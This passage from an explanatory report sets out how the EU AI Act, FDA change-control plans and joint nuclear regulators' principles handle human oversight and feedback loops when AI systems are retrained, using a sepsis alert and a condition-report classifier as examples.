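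Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may do little to reduce it. The article doesn't set a sample size or require blind review.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

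It is unclear how far this covers the most common kind of retraining. A model that updates itself with every case plainly continues to learn, but one that stays fixed for three months until developers replace it arguably doesn't, even though the loop works the same way in both. A cautious provider would treat both as covered. The Act also lets a provider describe planned changes to a learning system during its initial assessment, so that they don't count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment.

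These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement makes frequent retraining impractical. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

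Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, manufacturers should describe their planned changes, explain how they will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation should cover how they will collect new data, retrain the model and measure the result against criteria set beforehand.

For the sepsis alert, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new hospital records if the new model performs at least as well as the old one on separate test patients. This condition would not prevent a feedback loop, because the alert would have affected both the training and test data. The manufacturer would have to address this in the plan, for example by requiring a record of which warnings staff acted on.

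The plan makes the manufacturer commit to a test before seeing the results, which removes the temptation to choose a test that suits them. However, it applies only to software that counts as a medical device, and the FDA approves the method, not each retrained model.

### Principles from three nuclear regulators

The rules are loosest for nuclear plants. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, British and American regulators, but its disclaimer states that the principles are neither requirements nor guidance.

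The regulators warn that retraining can cause overfitting or introduce new biases, and they advise care in choosing the data and the tests. Their passage on retraining does not mention labels generated by the system itself. They note that evidence of good performance can quickly go out of date when a system changes in response to feedback, which is a good reason to repeat the release test for every new model.

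The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. They give the example of an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, the reactor shuts down with it, and the reactor's safety systems have to work harder than they should. A classifier for condition reports could have a similar effect if it files early signs of wear as unimportant, even though it controls no equipment.

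The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also worry that people will stop monitoring a system that usually works and will no longer be an effective backup. They suggest more training and a minimum level of qualification for staff whose jobs AI supports. They want operators to work out how people would take control from a system and when they could give it back. A plant that stops its classifier would also need to decide when to give back control. It could do so after a run of 100 correct decisions under full review, as in Dodge's plan.
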